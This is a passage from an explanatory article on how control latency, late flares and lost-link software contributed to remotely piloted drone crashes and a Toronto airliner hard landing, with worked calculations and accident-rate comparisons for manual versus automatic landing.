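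The pilots made the kind of errors the crossover model predicts. At short delays they rolled too far or not far enough, and at longer ones they sometimes ended up turning the opposite way from the one they intended. At delays of 0.75 seconds or more, their speed also varied widely, because the throttle and speed brakes lagged too. In the fast fights, scores barely changed between delays of 0.5 and 1.0 seconds. Thirtyacre suggests this was because pilots could hold one long turn, which required fewer changes of direction.

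The scores probably understate the harm from delay, because the pilots' simulated aircraft could outmanoeuvre the opponent's and so recover from bad positions. Technique also mattered. One pilot averaged 0.67 with a 1.25-second delay, better than the group's average with no delay.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, looked for signs of strain that appear before performance suffers. Ten volunteers used a joystick to steer a simulated robot along a route, with their commands delayed by 0 to 500 milliseconds, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. Brain activity associated with mental effort first changed significantly at delays of between 100 and 200 milliseconds. Driving became significantly slower and less accurate at delays of between 200 and 300 milliseconds. The volunteers seem to have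 worked harder to compensate for the delay before it affected their driving.

The volunteers slowed down as the delay grew, which was sensible because a slower robot drifts less far before a correction arrives. A pilot has less freedom to slow down, because an aeroplane that flies too slowly stalls.

The researchers found no significant change in brain activity between delays of 400 and 500 milliseconds. They took this to mean that people had reached the limit of the effort they could devote to the task, and suggested 400 milliseconds as the maximum allowable delay. The study had only ten participants, so the lack of a significant change is weak evidence of a limit. A maximum of 400 milliseconds would also be generous, since driving had already deteriorated at 300 milliseconds.

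### Software at the far end of the link has the same problem

These oscillations have causes other than slow human reactions. Khalil and Kwon tested a software controller instead of a human driver on a lane-keeping task in a driving simulator. The software received the video at the remote end of the link, found the lane markings and sent back steering commands. Its target speed was a constant 30 kilometres per hour. The researchers ran it 180 times, 30 in each of six conditions.

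| Median video latency, one-way | Median command latency, one-way | Sum | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 ms | about 9 ms | 71 ms | 100% |
| 136 ms | about 9 ms | 145 ms | 93% |
| 211 ms | about 9 ms | 220 ms | 50% |
| 287 ms | about 9 ms | 296 ms | 37% |
| 211 ms | 83 ms | 294 ms | 30% |
| 287 ms | 108 ms | 395 ms | 10% |

As the delay increased, the car turned late, overshot and swung from side to side. Khalil and Kwon report that control collapsed somewhere between 150 and 225 milliseconds of added one-way video latency. The measured latencies at those two settings, which include the system's own delay, were 211 and 287 milliseconds.

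The researchers also stress that delaying the commands worsened performance even when the video delay stayed the same. The crossover model explains this simply, because its formula includes only the total delay. In the two conditions where the delays added up to about 295 milliseconds, the split between video and commands was very different, but the car completed 11 of 30 runs in one and 9 of 30 in the other. A designer could therefore gain about as much from faster video compression as from cutting the same amount of delay on the command link.

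Aircraft flown by software over a delayed link show a similar pattern. In more than two million simulated flights of an F-16 fighter between waypoints, Pang and colleagues found that the success rate fell sharply once latency and signal loss passed a threshold. Courses with tighter turns needed lower latency. In one case, the aircraft circled a waypoint forever at a one-way latency of 63 milliseconds but reached it at 62 and 64. A drone that passes a test at one delay may therefore fail at a slightly different one.

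### A tolerable delay depends on the task

A delay of a quarter of a second was harmless in the dogfights, but the tolerable delay varies from flight to flight. A pilot who has to make corrections twice as fast can tolerate only half the total delay. In *Requirements of End-to-End Delays in Remote Control Channel* (2021), Brodņevs and Kutins point out that there were no requirements for how much delay is permissible in directly controlled drones. Without such requirements, an engineer cannot say whether a mobile-phone or satellite network is good enough for a landing.

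Keeping aircraft apart is a much slower task. An air traffic controller speaks to the remote pilot, who enters a command and sends it to the aircraft. The controller then waits to see the aircraft turn. Bulusu, Chatterji and colleagues, in *Impact of Latency and Reliability on Separation Assurance with Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, cite a simulator study in which the whole process took up to a minute with pilots flying a Reaper by hand. The link can account for only a second or two of that minute.

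The NASA team then simulated 100 flights arriving at an airport, up to half of them remotely piloted. No aircraft came too close together when responses took up to 30 seconds and fewer than 20 percent of messages were lost. The simulation left out wind and navigation errors, so a real airport would need stricter limits. Even so, a controller who plans several minutes ahead is hardly affected by a delay that would make a landing impossible.

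### What the aircraft does when the link fails

A link can also fail completely, so the aircraft needs rules for what to do when that happens. A Reaper at cruising height can follow its preset emergency mission, but one moving at high speed on a runway has to stop or fly within seconds.

On 13 June 2021, a Reaper was taking off from a base in U.S. Central Command's region, which includes the Middle East. AFSOC, the Air Force's special operations command, reported that the launch crew lost the downlink, which carries the picture and readings to the ground. The aircraft's software prepared to continue the takeoff without an uplink, which carries the crew's commands. The aircraft crashed before leaving the ground.

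The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a later crash explains why a Reaper may continue a takeoff with nobody in control. The Reaper's "high-speed lost link logic" is meant to take the aircraft away from the ground, people and buildings, regain the link and, if necessary, fly the aircraft back to a recovery location. An aircraft near takeoff speed may run off the runway if it brakes, but once it is in the air it has time to reconnect.

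Losing the downlink is dangerous because the crew can no longer see whether the aircraft is stopping or accelerating, and may act on a different plan from the software. If the uplink still works, or comes back, a command to stop can reach an aircraft that is already committed to flying.

In 2015, the brief return of a lost control link helped to wreck a Predator drone. The uplink failed during takeoff, and the sensor operator was slow to cut the connection, a step that would have let the aircraft continue by itself. According to U.S. Air Force investigators, the uplink came back for a moment and delivered the pilot's right-rudder command. The aircraft swerved across the runway into a position from which an automatic takeoff was very unlikely to succeed. The link failed again, and the aircraft ran onto uneven ground and lost its landing gear and tails.

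Something similar happened to a Reaper at Kanoya Air Base in Japan on 22 August 2023. The pilot landed by hand and moved the throttle to idle. Three seconds after touchdown the uplink failed, so the software applied full power and the aircraft took off again. The crew should have set their throttle to match the software's setting or switched off the ground antenna, but did neither. Six seconds after liftoff the link returned, giving control back to the pilot with the throttle still at idle. The aircraft stalled four seconds later. The pilot pulled the nose up steeply, which deepened the stall, and did not push the throttle forward until 11 seconds after the link returned. The aircraft hit the runway four seconds later.

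The investigators named both the lost uplink and the crew's failure to follow the go-around procedure as causes. The design also created a hazard, because the returning link could change the throttle before the pilot deliberately took over. If the aircraft had kept its own throttle setting until then, the returning link would not have cut the power.

Lost-link rules also depend on the aircraft carrying them out. Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* (2019) reports that a Predator flying from Incirlik in Turkey lost its satellite link, never attempted its emergency mission and crashed. The link can also fail for mundane reasons. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* reports that a Reaper in Kuwait lost its uplink in September 2020 while rolling out after landing, because another crew was trying to launch a drone on the same frequency.

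### Ways around the delay

A predictive display shows the pilot where the aircraft should be by now. The ground station feeds the pilot's commands into a mathematical model of the aircraft and draws the expected response before the real picture arrives. If the prediction is accurate, the pilot can again correct quickly without starting an oscillation.

*Improving UAV Handling Qualities Using Time Delay Compensation* (Thurling, 2000) tested a predictive display with research pilots flying a real drone. The pilots had to match the aircraft's pitch to a moving target while the researchers added delay. With the display, they tolerated twice as much delay and had a much lower workload, but they did not track the target more accurately. In later simulations, an improved predictor brought tracking back to the level without added delay, so flaws in the first predictor, rather than in the idea of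 a predictive display, probably caused some of the shortfall in flight.

But a model cannot predict a gust that the ground station has no data on yet. Pang and colleagues cite research showing that unpredictable disturbances can make these predictions unreliable, and that the predictions work best when the delay is stable. The TNO studies also found that well-designed displays made up for only part of the loss caused by poor video.

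The other remedy is to have the pilot command a path, as a supervisor does, and leave the quick corrections to software on board. With a total delay of 0.1 seconds, the software could correct at almost 8 radians per second and keep the same 45-degree margin. Thirtyacre recommends a similar arrangement for future remote fighters, in which the aircraft controls or limits its own airspeed. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the 49th Wing certifies all its Reaper trainees on automatic takeoff and landing in a simulator.

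This works only if the software is on the vehicle. The lane-keeping controller reacted faster than any person, but it ran at the operator's end of the link, so its commands were still delayed.

Commanding a path does not help when the path must suddenly change. If a truck drives onto the runway, the remote pilot may see it a second late, and the command to go around may take another second to reach the aircraft. If the pilot also takes 4.1 seconds to respond, as airline pilots surprised by a stall did, a Reaper descending at 800 feet per minute will lose about 80 feet before it begins to climb.

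## How does a late response cause a hard landing?

An aircraft needs height to slow its descent, and a pilot who flares late has less height left. In a simple calculation, flaring one second late triples the vertical speed at touchdown. A late flare alone would rarely break an airliner's landing gear. In most real accidents, another factor adds to the effect of the delay, such as low airspeed, a gust, a landing on one wheel or a wrong correction after a bounce.

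### The last seconds of a landing

On a steady approach, the upward forces on the aircraft balance its weight. To flare, the pilot raises the nose so that the wings meet the air at a steeper angle and produce slightly more lift, which slows the descent. The pilot also closes the throttle, and the aircraft should settle onto its main wheels as its speed falls.

Endeavor Air, a regional airline owned by Delta, tells pilots of its CRJ-900 jets to begin the flare between 30 and 20 feet and to touch down with the nose 3 to 8 degrees up, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation A25O0021 preliminary report* (2025). Above 11 degrees, the tail may hit the runway. The airline defines a hard landing as a landing at a descent rate above 600 feet per minute, or 10 feet per second. At that rate, an aircraft descends from 30 feet to 20 in one second,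 so the pilot has about a second to start the flare.

Gusts can change lift sharply because lift depends on the square of the airspeed. When a headwind suddenly drops, momentum keeps the aircraft's ground speed the same, so air flows more slowly over its wings. A drone flying at 64 knots that loses 10 knots of headwind loses 29 percent of its lift, while an airliner at 149 knots loses 13 percent. At first, the drone's descent rate would grow by about 9 feet per second every second, and the airliner's by about 4. Sinking changes the angle of the oncoming air and restores some of the lift, but a drone 30 feet up may reach the runway before that happens.

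### What half a second costs

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 10 feet per second, the flare should begin at 30 feet, and it slows the descent by a constant 1.6 feet per second every second. This takes extra lift equal to only 5 percent of the aircraft's weight. The standard formula for constant deceleration gives the vertical speed at touchdown, v:

v² = v₀² − 2ah

Here v₀ is the descent rate before the flare, a is the deceleration and h is the height left when the flare begins. If the pilot flares on time, v² = 100 − 2 × 1.6 × 30 = 4, so the aircraft touches down at 2 feet per second. Each second of delay uses up 10 feet of height.

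The landing gear has to absorb the vertical energy, which grows with the square of the vertical speed.

| Start of flare | Height left | Vertical speed at touchdown | Vertical energy, compared with an on-time flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 30 ft | 2.0 ft/s | 1 |
| 0.5 s late | 25 ft | 4.5 ft/s | 5 times |
| 1 s late | 20 ft | 6.0 ft/s | 9 times |
| 2 s late | 10 ft | 8.2 ft/s | 17 times |
| No flare | 0 ft | 10.0 ft/s | 25 times |

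A pilot who notices the delay can pull back harder. To touch down at 2 feet per second after starting one second late, the pilot needs a deceleration of 2.4 feet per second squared, which is 1.5 times the planned deceleration. Starting two seconds late requires three times the planned deceleration. A slow aircraft may stall before its wings can produce enough lift for this, and a steep nose-up attitude brings the tail close to the runway.

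Latency has the same effect if the pilot does not allow for it. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Mishap Investigation Board Report* on a 2010 Predator crash gives a delay of 0.2 seconds for the direct radio link and roughly 2 seconds for the satellite link, but does not specify whether these are one-way or round-trip. In the example, a flare that is 0.2 seconds late raises the touchdown speed to 3.2 feet per second, and a flare that is 2 seconds late raises it to 8.2. A remote pilot who knows that the delay is always 2 seconds could command the flare at 50 feet instead of 30, but could not command a correction to a gust before it arrives.

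### What landing gear can absorb

U.S. certification rules require a large airliner's structure to withstand a landing at 10 feet per second at its maximum design landing weight, and its landing gear must survive a test at 12 feet per second. The CRJ-900's main shock absorbers are designed for 12 feet per second, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada. A flare one second late, with a touchdown at 6 feet per second, produces a quarter of the vertical energy of a landing at 12. An airliner that begins from a normal descent rate would hit at the 10-feet-per-second limit even if it did not flare at all, so it has a good deal of protection against a slow pilot.

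Some drones have much less. The Predator's main landing gear has no shock absorbers and relies on the springiness of its carbon-fibre legs. This saves weight, so the drone can stay in the air longer. In the 2010 crash, a main leg broke after a touchdown at 7.2 feet per second (432 feet per minute), which is not a hard landing by Endeavor's definition.

The calculation also assumes that the extra lift appears at once and stays constant, whereas a real aircraft takes time to raise its nose and loses speed as it does so. It leaves out gusts and the cushioning effect of air trapped between the wings and the ground. It also treats the landing gear as a single unit, but an aircraft that lands with one wing low hits the ground with one leg first, as the Predator did.

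### Why the second impact can be worse than the first

Tyres and landing-gear legs push back when a landing compresses them. If the wings are still producing enough lift, the aircraft leaves the runway again. It is then a few feet up, slower and often at idle power. If it rises 3 feet and comes down with lift equal to only half its weight, it will hit the runway at almost 10 feet per second, faster than the 6 feet per second that results from flaring one second late.

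Landing on the nose wheel is especially likely to cause repeated bounces. The nose wheel is ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, so the impact throws the nose up and the wings lift the aircraft off the runway. A pilot who sees the nose rise may push the stick forward. By the time the aircraft responds, the nose is already falling, and the forward stick drives it harder into the runway. This series of growing bounces is called a porpoise, and is a form of pilot-induced oscillation. The pilot can stop it by holding the nose slightly up and adding power to go around.

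On 4 April 2014, a student pilot was flaring a Predator at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada when a sudden change in the wind reduced its lift and made it bounce. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Bothersome, Breezy Bounce* reports that the student applied full throttle but did not follow the standard procedure of raising the nose after a bounce. The student tried to level the aircraft and overcorrected, and it kept bouncing until it lost its landing gear. Air Force Times' *Winds, pilot error caused April Predator crash* (2014) puts the damage at $4.5 million. The investigators thought it "highly likely" that the aircraft would have recovered if the student had responded correctly, so the student's corrections seem to have caused most of the damage.

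Pulling back too hard on the controls can also damage an aircraft during landing. The Tribune's *AAIU Report* describes a Turkish Airlines Airbus A321neo that drifted in gusty wind at Dublin, touched down on one main wheel and bounced slightly. The captain called for a go-around after the second touchdown. The first officer applied full power, as a go-around requires, but also pulled the sidestick all the way back. The tail hit the runway just before the aircraft took off again, tearing a 3.4-metre gash in its underside. Irish investigators listed startle and surprise among the contributing factors. The first officer responded promptly with the right manoeuvre but pulled back too far, so a faster response would not have prevented the damage.

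### A late flare at Fort Huachuca

On the night of 6 November 2008, a U.S. Customs and Border Protection pilot was taking a test at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, to qualify to land the agency's MQ-9 drones. He had about 9,000 flying hours, but only about 100 on the MQ-9. The evaluator had made more than 5,000 drone landings. RecallCheck's *GENERAL ATOMICS MQ-9* reproduces the NTSB's account of the accident.

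The pilot made two landings using the fixed camera in the nose, the second much smoother than the first. On the next circuit, the evaluator told him to switch to the camera in the sensor ball underneath. This camera was about 3 feet lower, had a slightly narrower view and used gyroscopes to keep its picture steady. Pilots said it gave them a different impression of the touchdown.

The pilot began the flare closer to the runway than before and raised the nose less. The aircraft hit with its nose one degree down and bounced. He pushed the stick forward, and the aircraft hit slightly harder, pitching up to about 5 degrees. He pushed the stick further forward, and the aircraft bounced again. After the third bounce the stick moved back, but the nose was already dropping, and the aircraft struck the runway as much as 15 degrees nose-down. The nose wheel broke and the aircraft slid off the runway.

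The NTSB judged that the change of camera had probably contributed to the late flare. The camera's lower position would, if anything, make the runway look closer and prompt an earlier flare. The narrower view and the stabilized picture are more plausible reasons, since a picture that moves less makes it harder for the pilot to see how the nose is moving. The agency's training had no standards for landing with this camera.

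Habit may also have contributed. The evaluator told investigators that MQ-9 pilots tended not to flare much because several of the drones had struck their tails on landing. If habit did contribute, the pilot kept the flare shallow partly on purpose, and a pilot who reacted faster would have done the same.

The evaluator put his hand on the stick during the bounces and pulled it back. Aviation Safety Network, summarising the NTSB's analysis, reports that this correction came too late. It may also have had no effect, because pressing a trim button on top of the stick stopped the stick from moving the control surfaces, and the evaluator could not tell whether he had pressed it.

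A timely flare to the normal attitude would probably have prevented the accident. Once the bouncing began, the pilot needed to stop pushing forward, and pushing sooner would not have helped. A faster response would have helped the evaluator, because he was making the right correction.

The FAA suspended the agency's permission to train pilots on the drone at Fort Huachuca, then restored it, and landing training resumed on 17 February 2009. Two days later, another of the agency's MQ-9s landed hard at the same airfield and struck its tail. The NTSB blamed the student's improper flare in a tailwind and the instructor's delayed response, according to the report reproduced by RecallCheck. The drone from the 2008 accident later lost its nose wheel again, after an improper flare led to a nose-first touchdown and an oscillation, according to Aviation Safety Network. In 2020, an inadequate flare led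 to another such oscillation, which destroyed an MQ-9 at San Angelo, Texas, according to RecallCheck's *GENERAL ATOMICS MQ-9B*.

### A Predator that was too slow to flare

The 2010 Predator crash happened on 20 April at Victorville, California, and the Air Force released its report in August. A student pilot was practising a touch-and-go, a landing followed immediately by another takeoff. He had flown Predators for 945 hours, but mostly at altitude with the autopilot on. This was only the second graded flight of his landing course.

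The times below are approximate, counted back from the impact.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 | The aircraft nears its 100-knot limit for extended landing gear, and the student closes the throttle. |
| 12 | The airspeed falls below the acceptable range, with the throttle still closed. |
| 5 | At about 30 feet and 64 knots, the aircraft begins to roll left. |
| 3 | The student applies full power and commands the nose up. |
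| 2 | The airspeed is 54 knots, below the stall speed of about 57, and the instructor grabs the stick. |
| 0 | The left wheel hits the runway at 7.2 feet per second, with the left wing 10 degrees low. |

The recommended approach speed was 80 knots. The investigators blamed both pilots for not recognising that the aircraft was too slow. The instructor was watching the student drift left of the runway's centreline and ordered a go-around because of it, without realising how slow they were.

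The direct link delayed signals by only 0.2 seconds, while the throttle stayed at idle for 25 seconds. The ground station's other limitations probably did more harm. The pilots could not feel or hear the aircraft slowing. The station also had no second set of controls for the instructor, so he had to reach over the student's shoulder. From there he could not work the stick and throttle at the same time or reach the rudder pedals.

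The investigation's president (an F-16 pilot who had once flown Predators) and a very experienced Predator instructor tried the go-around in a simulator. From 30 feet and 61 knots, they barely succeeded in still air. In a moderate, gusting wind, they succeeded about once in eight attempts, even though they knew the gust was coming. The U.S. Air Force concluded that the instructor in the accident would have had to react flawlessly within about five seconds, and called such an intervention "nearly impossible" in this aircraft.

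The student could have easily saved the approach by adding power 12 seconds before impact. He chose full power at 3 seconds, which was the right response but too late, and his large pitch and roll commands further reduced the wings' lift. A gust probably made the drone sink faster. A witness estimated the wind at 30 miles per hour just before the crash, but the investigators could not confirm the gust because the drone measured wind only once a second.

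The impact put more than 4,300 pounds of force on the left leg. Its normal limit was 2,254 pounds, and its ultimate limit, which includes a 50 percent safety margin, was 3,381 pounds. Investigators also found that one part of the leg had been fitted upside down. The manufacturer argued that this made little difference because the load was so far above the limit, but the Air Force could not determine whether a correctly built leg would have held.

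### Fifteen seconds at Kanoya

In the Reaper crash at Kanoya in August 2023, the link returned during a go-around and cut the engine's power. The hard landing came 33 seconds after the normal touchdown.

| Seconds after first touchdown | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The aircraft lands normally, and the pilot moves the throttle to idle. |
| 3 | The uplink fails, and the software applies full power. |
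| 12 | The aircraft lifts off. |
| 18 | The uplink returns, and the engine goes to idle to match the pilot's throttle. |
| 22 | The aircraft stalls and begins to descend. |
| 29 | The pilot applies full throttle and pulls the nose up steeply. |
| 33 | The aircraft hits the runway. |

Between the loss of the uplink and its return, the crew had 15 seconds to push the throttle forward or switch off the ground antenna. This is more than three times as long as surprised airline pilots took to respond to a stall. Even a moderately fast response would very probably have prevented this crash.

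The crew had plenty of warning. A loud beep sounded, a red message showed that the uplink was lost, and the picture changed from daylight television to infrared. They had experienced link problems every day of their deployment, and cockpit recordings show that the pilot knew he could disconnect the antenna. But the U.S. Air Force found that they recognised the go-around but did not realise that the lost-link software was flying it. They therefore saw no reason to move the throttle, which had no effect at that point.

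The pilot had planned an automatic landing but took over because the aircraft was too high on its approach. The link later failed, and when it returned, it restored his throttle setting only because he had been flying by hand at the time of the failure.

The wind was light and the sky was clear. When the link failed, the crew was using an antenna arrangement unsuited to landing because a cable was damaged, and the ground antenna was misaligned.

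However, cutting the link can itself cause an accident. In another Reaper accident, at Victorville in January 2023, the aircraft rose no more than 18 feet before it came down hard on the runway. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that investigators named the crew's decision to cut the link as the primary cause. A crew therefore needs to know what the aircraft is doing before deciding whether to cut the link.

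### Damage from an earlier landing at Cannon

Two weeks after Kanoya, on 5 September 2023, a Reaper ran off the runway at Cannon Air Force Base in New Mexico. It had hit three runway edge lights during an earlier touch-and-go. When it landed again, its nose-wheel steering did not work and the pilot could not steer by braking harder on one side. The nose gear collapsed and the sensor unit broke off. The damage cost $2.9 million.

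AFSOC attributed the accident to pilot error, poor crew coordination and environmental conditions. Faster reactions on the final landing would not have helped much, because the pilot could not steer the aircraft on the ground. They would have been useful during the earlier touch-and-go, before the aircraft reached the lights.

The four main drone accidents had different mixtures of causes:

| Accident | Slow response | Wrong response | Poor view | Weather |
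|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Huachuca, 2008 | Late flare and late intervention | Forward stick after the bounces | A different camera, at night | Light wind, clear sky |
| Victorville, 2010 | Power added 3 seconds before impact | Large pitch and roll commands near the stall | Displays only, with no feel of the aircraft | Probable gust |
| Kanoya, 2023 | Throttle at idle for 26 seconds after the link failed | Nose raised too steeply | Not a cause | Not a cause |
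| Cannon, 2023 | Not identified as a cause | Pilot error and poor crew coordination | Not identified as a cause | Environmental conditions contributed |

### An airliner that reached the flare too fast

This kind of accident can also happen with pilots on board. On 17 February 2025, Delta Connection flight 4819, a CRJ-900 flown by Endeavor Air, was landing at Toronto in a wind of 28 knots, gusting to 35. The first officer was flying. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada has published a timeline based on data from the flight recorders.

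| Seconds before touchdown | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13.6 | At 153 feet, a gust raises the airspeed to 154 knots, and the first officer reduces thrust. |
| 8.6 | The engines' fan speed has fallen from 64 to 43 percent, where it stays. |
| 3.6 | At 50 feet, the aircraft is descending at 1,114 feet per minute. |
| 2.6 | An automatic voice warns "sink rate", and the airspeed is down to 136 knots. |
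| Less than 1 | The nose is 1 degree up, and the right wing is about 7 degrees low. |
| 0 | The right main wheels hit the runway at 18.3 feet per second. |

A plane descending at 18.3 feet per second hits the runway with 2.3 times the vertical energy of one descending at 12 feet per second, the rate its shock absorbers were designed for. Most of the first impact also fell on one side. A brace on the right landing gear broke, the gear folded and the right wing came off. Leaking fuel caught fire, and the fuselage rolled upside down as it slid along the runway. All 80 people on board survived, 21 of them with injuries.

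The earlier formula suggests that a prompt flare would not have slowed the descent enough. If the pilot had begun the flare at 30 feet with the example's deceleration, the aircraft would still have hit at about 15.5 feet per second. To slow it to 10 feet per second, the pilot would have needed about two and a half times that deceleration, and the aircraft was already below its planned speed. The "sink rate" warning came 2.6 seconds before touchdown, so a pilot who took 4.1 seconds to respond, as is typical in a surprise stall, would not have moved the controls before the wheels hit.

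The crew had more time before that. The first officer reduced thrust when the gust raised the airspeed, a natural response to flying too fast. But as the airspeed fell again, the thrust stayed low and the descent steepened. Adding thrust during those ten seconds, or going around, might have prevented the accident. Visibility was probably not the problem, since it was six miles in blowing snow and the aircraft was following the runway's centreline.

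These are inferences from the recorded data, not the investigators' findings. In its February 2026 update, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada said it had tested the approach in a simulator and was still analysing the results. It said it was "too early" to draw conclusions about the causes, according to Castanet's *TSB says still 'too early' to determine cause of Pearson plane crash* (2026).

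## Do drones that land themselves crash less often?

Software that flares at the right height every time should prevent many of the hard landings that pilots make by hand, but it is much less clear whether it lowers the total number of crashes. Landing accidents accounted for only about 15 percent of the Predators that the U.S. Air Force had lost by 2009. The U.S. Army's Gray Eagle, which lands itself, has often crashed because of engine failure or lost link. Crews have also crashed drones as control passed between the software and a pilot.

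### How the software finds the runway

An automatic landing system has to know the aircraft's position relative to the runway much more precisely than ordinary navigation requires. GCN, a publication on government technology, describes the system on the Army's Shadow, a small reconnaissance drone. A radar antenna on the ground tracks a transponder on the aircraft, a device that answers the radar's signal, and measures the aircraft's direction and its angle above the horizon. With the distance, this gives the height:

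height = distance × sin(angle)

On a 3-degree approach, a drone 1,000 feet from the antenna is 52 feet up. An error of a tenth of a degree changes the calculated height by less than 2 feet at that distance, but by almost 9 feet when the drone is 5,000 feet away. The height measurement therefore becomes more accurate as the drone nears the ground, where precision matters most.

According to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *MQ-9 Program Office completes ATLC testing*, the Reaper relies on onboard sensors instead and can land itself after losing its control link. It still needs reference points for the runway. The blog Alert 5 reports that for one landing in the July 2021 test, these points came from images taken by the drone's own cameras. Other drones use differential GPS, in which a ground receiver at a known location measures the error in its satellite position and sends the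 aircraft a correction.

The software compares the measured position with the planned glide path and adjusts pitch, roll and speed. To flare, it reduces its target descent rate as the height shrinks. One common rule is:

target descent rate = height ÷ T + touchdown rate

The designer chooses the time T. If T is 3.75 seconds and the touchdown rate is 2 feet per second, the target descent rate is 10 feet per second at 30 feet, 6 at 15 feet and 2 at the runway. If the altimeter read 20 feet too high, the aircraft would touch down at 7.3 feet per second.

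The Shadow's software also aborts a landing if a crosswind pushes the drone outside the limits it sets around the glide path. The drone then circles and tries again. Russ Walker, a vice president at the Shadow's manufacturer, told GCN that the drone had flown more than 100,000 missions with this system and that he remembered very few landing incidents caused by it. This is encouraging, but it is a manufacturer's recollection rather than an accident count.

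### The Pentagon's case against landing by hand

On 27 April 2009, John Young, the Pentagon's head of weapons buying, criticised the Air Force for leaving automatic landing out of the Predator's budget. He said the Air Force had lost a third of its Predators, while the Army, whose drones could land themselves, had lost "an insignificant fraction", according to Stars and Stripes' *Official: Air Force losing more drones than Army*.

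Young's spokesman, Chris Isleib, later emailed reporters to correct the numbers, *Young Slams AF Over UAV Dough* (2009) reports. The Air Force had bought 195 Predators since 1994 and lost 65 of them in Class A accidents, the most serious category. Human error accounted for 36 percent of those losses, and many of the errors stemmed from problems with the ground station. About 15 percent of the total happened during landing. Isleib said the Pentagon did not have similar data for the Shadow, the Army drone that Young had cited as the better example.

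Without the Army's figures, nobody could check the comparison. The Predator figures alone suggest a modest benefit. Fifteen percent of the 65 losses is about 10 aircraft, so perfect landings would have reduced the losses from 33 percent of the fleet to 28 percent. Young similarly estimated that automatic landing could have avoided "probably a sixth" of the losses, according to Malenic, in *Pentagon Raps Air Force For Omitting Auto-Landing Feature On Predator Drones*. Isleib gave a higher figure, a 25 percent cut in the accident rate, but this included improvements to the ground stations.

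The 36 percent figure also depends on how investigators assign causes. An Air Force study reported by FlightGlobal attributed 12 of 15 serious Predator accidents between 1997 and 2003 to mechanical failure. Williams found human factors in 67 percent of 15 Predator accidents between the end of 1999 and the end of 2003, according to Jaussi and Hoffmann's 2018 review, *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates*. Williams allowed each accident to have several causes, so both results can be right if the Air Force study assigned only one primary cause. The Air Force study would then count an engine failure that a pilot handled badly as mechanical, while Williams would also count it under human factors.

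### Why the two fleets are hard to compare

A crash that destroyed a Predator, which cost $3 million to $4 million, exceeded the $1 million threshold for a Class A accident, but a crash that destroyed a Shadow did not. Army Times counted 271 Shadow accidents, and the only one in Class A was a mid-air collision with a transport aircraft. In 2011, the Army had 69 Shadow accidents in 126,874 flight hours, or about 54 per 100,000 hours. Some Shadow accidents happened at landing, when the arresting net failed to catch the drone.

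The Army's records were also incomplete. According to the Washington Post's *When Drones Fall From The Sky* (2014), Army safety officials wrote in June 2013 that its drones had crashed at 10 times the rate of its manned aircraft over the previous nine months. They added that the true figure was worse because commanders had not reported many accidents. The article also reports that the Army had lost about 55 percent of its Hunter drones.

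Crews and missions differed too. Air Force officers with pilot training flew the Predator, while enlisted soldiers who did not need experience in ordinary aircraft operated the Shadow. The Register's *USAF slammed for pranging Predators on manual* treats the better record of the Army's less expensively trained crews as a point in favour of automatic landing. But the Shadow stayed within radio range of its ground station, while the Predator flew long satellite-controlled missions and came back with little fuel. An Air Force commander at Kandahar told GCN that landing one in a crosswind was like flying a paper aeroplane, and that his crews had no nearby runway better aligned with the wind. Adams (2005) reports that researchers studying military drone accidents had already kept each service's data separate because of such differences.

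Accident rates also generally fall as a fleet accumulates flight hours, as Jaussi and Hoffmann point out. One earlier study compared the Predator, which had reached about 141,000 hours, with the A-10 attack jet, which had more than 4 million. It is fairer to compare two aircraft at the same point in their histories.

The Predator's later record is the strongest reason to doubt Young's explanation. Its Class A accident rate fell from 13.7 per 100,000 hours in its first dozen years to 4.79 from 2009 to about 2014, while crews were still landing it by hand. The Air Force Safety Center's *Safety at center of growing RPA requirement* credits better pilot training and changes to the airframe. Air & Space Forces Magazine adds that the Air Force had moved landing crews close to the runways, which removed the satellite delay behind many landing accidents. It also says that no automatic landing system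 was available for the Predator in 2009, and that the one on the larger Global Hawk was too heavy for the Predator.

A higher cost threshold may account for a little of the fall. From fiscal year 2010, an accident that did not destroy the aircraft had to cause $2 million in damage, rather than $1 million, to count as Class A.

### The Gray Eagle's record

The Gray Eagle makes a better comparison than the Shadow because it is a larger aircraft derived from the Predator. Its manufacturer announced that the aircraft had completed its last 10,000 automatic takeoffs and landings without significant damage (Unmanned Systems Technology, 2013). Even with no failures in 10,000 attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000. The manufacturer could also have started counting after an accident, since the claim covers only the "last" 10,000.

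The Gray Eagle still crashed often. Army Times counted 54 accidents from 2011 to 2017, 35 of them in Class A. At least 11 of the 35 appear to have involved engine problems, and seven involved lost links. Four more involved uncommanded movements, three aircraft flew into mountains, and two ran out of fuel while circling. A landing system could have prevented few of these. The Army had one accident every 27,000 hours in 2011 and one every 5,108 hours in 2016. The drone landed automatically throughout, so something else must explain the fivefold increase.

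| Drone | Period | Usual landing | Class A accidents per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | First dozen years | By hand | 13.7 |
| Predator | 2009 to about 2014 | By hand | 4.79 |
| Reaper | Five years to about 2014 | By hand | 3.17 |
| Gray Eagle | Five years to September 2024 | Automatic | 6.03 |
| Gray Eagle | Year to September 2024 | Automatic | 1.55 |

The Gray Eagle figures come from the U.S. Army Combat Readiness Center's *FY24 Aviation Annual Assessment* (2025). Over five years, the automatically landed Gray Eagle had a higher rate than the hand-landed Predator and Reaper had a decade earlier. The comparison mixes services and periods, as Young's did, so it does not show that automatic landing made the Gray Eagle more dangerous.

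The latest year's rate of 1.55 comes from one accident in 64,516 hours. If the true rate had stayed at 6.03, the Army would have expected about four accidents in that time, with about a 10 percent chance of having one or none. Another accident a few weeks into the next fiscal year pushed that year's rate to 10.19.

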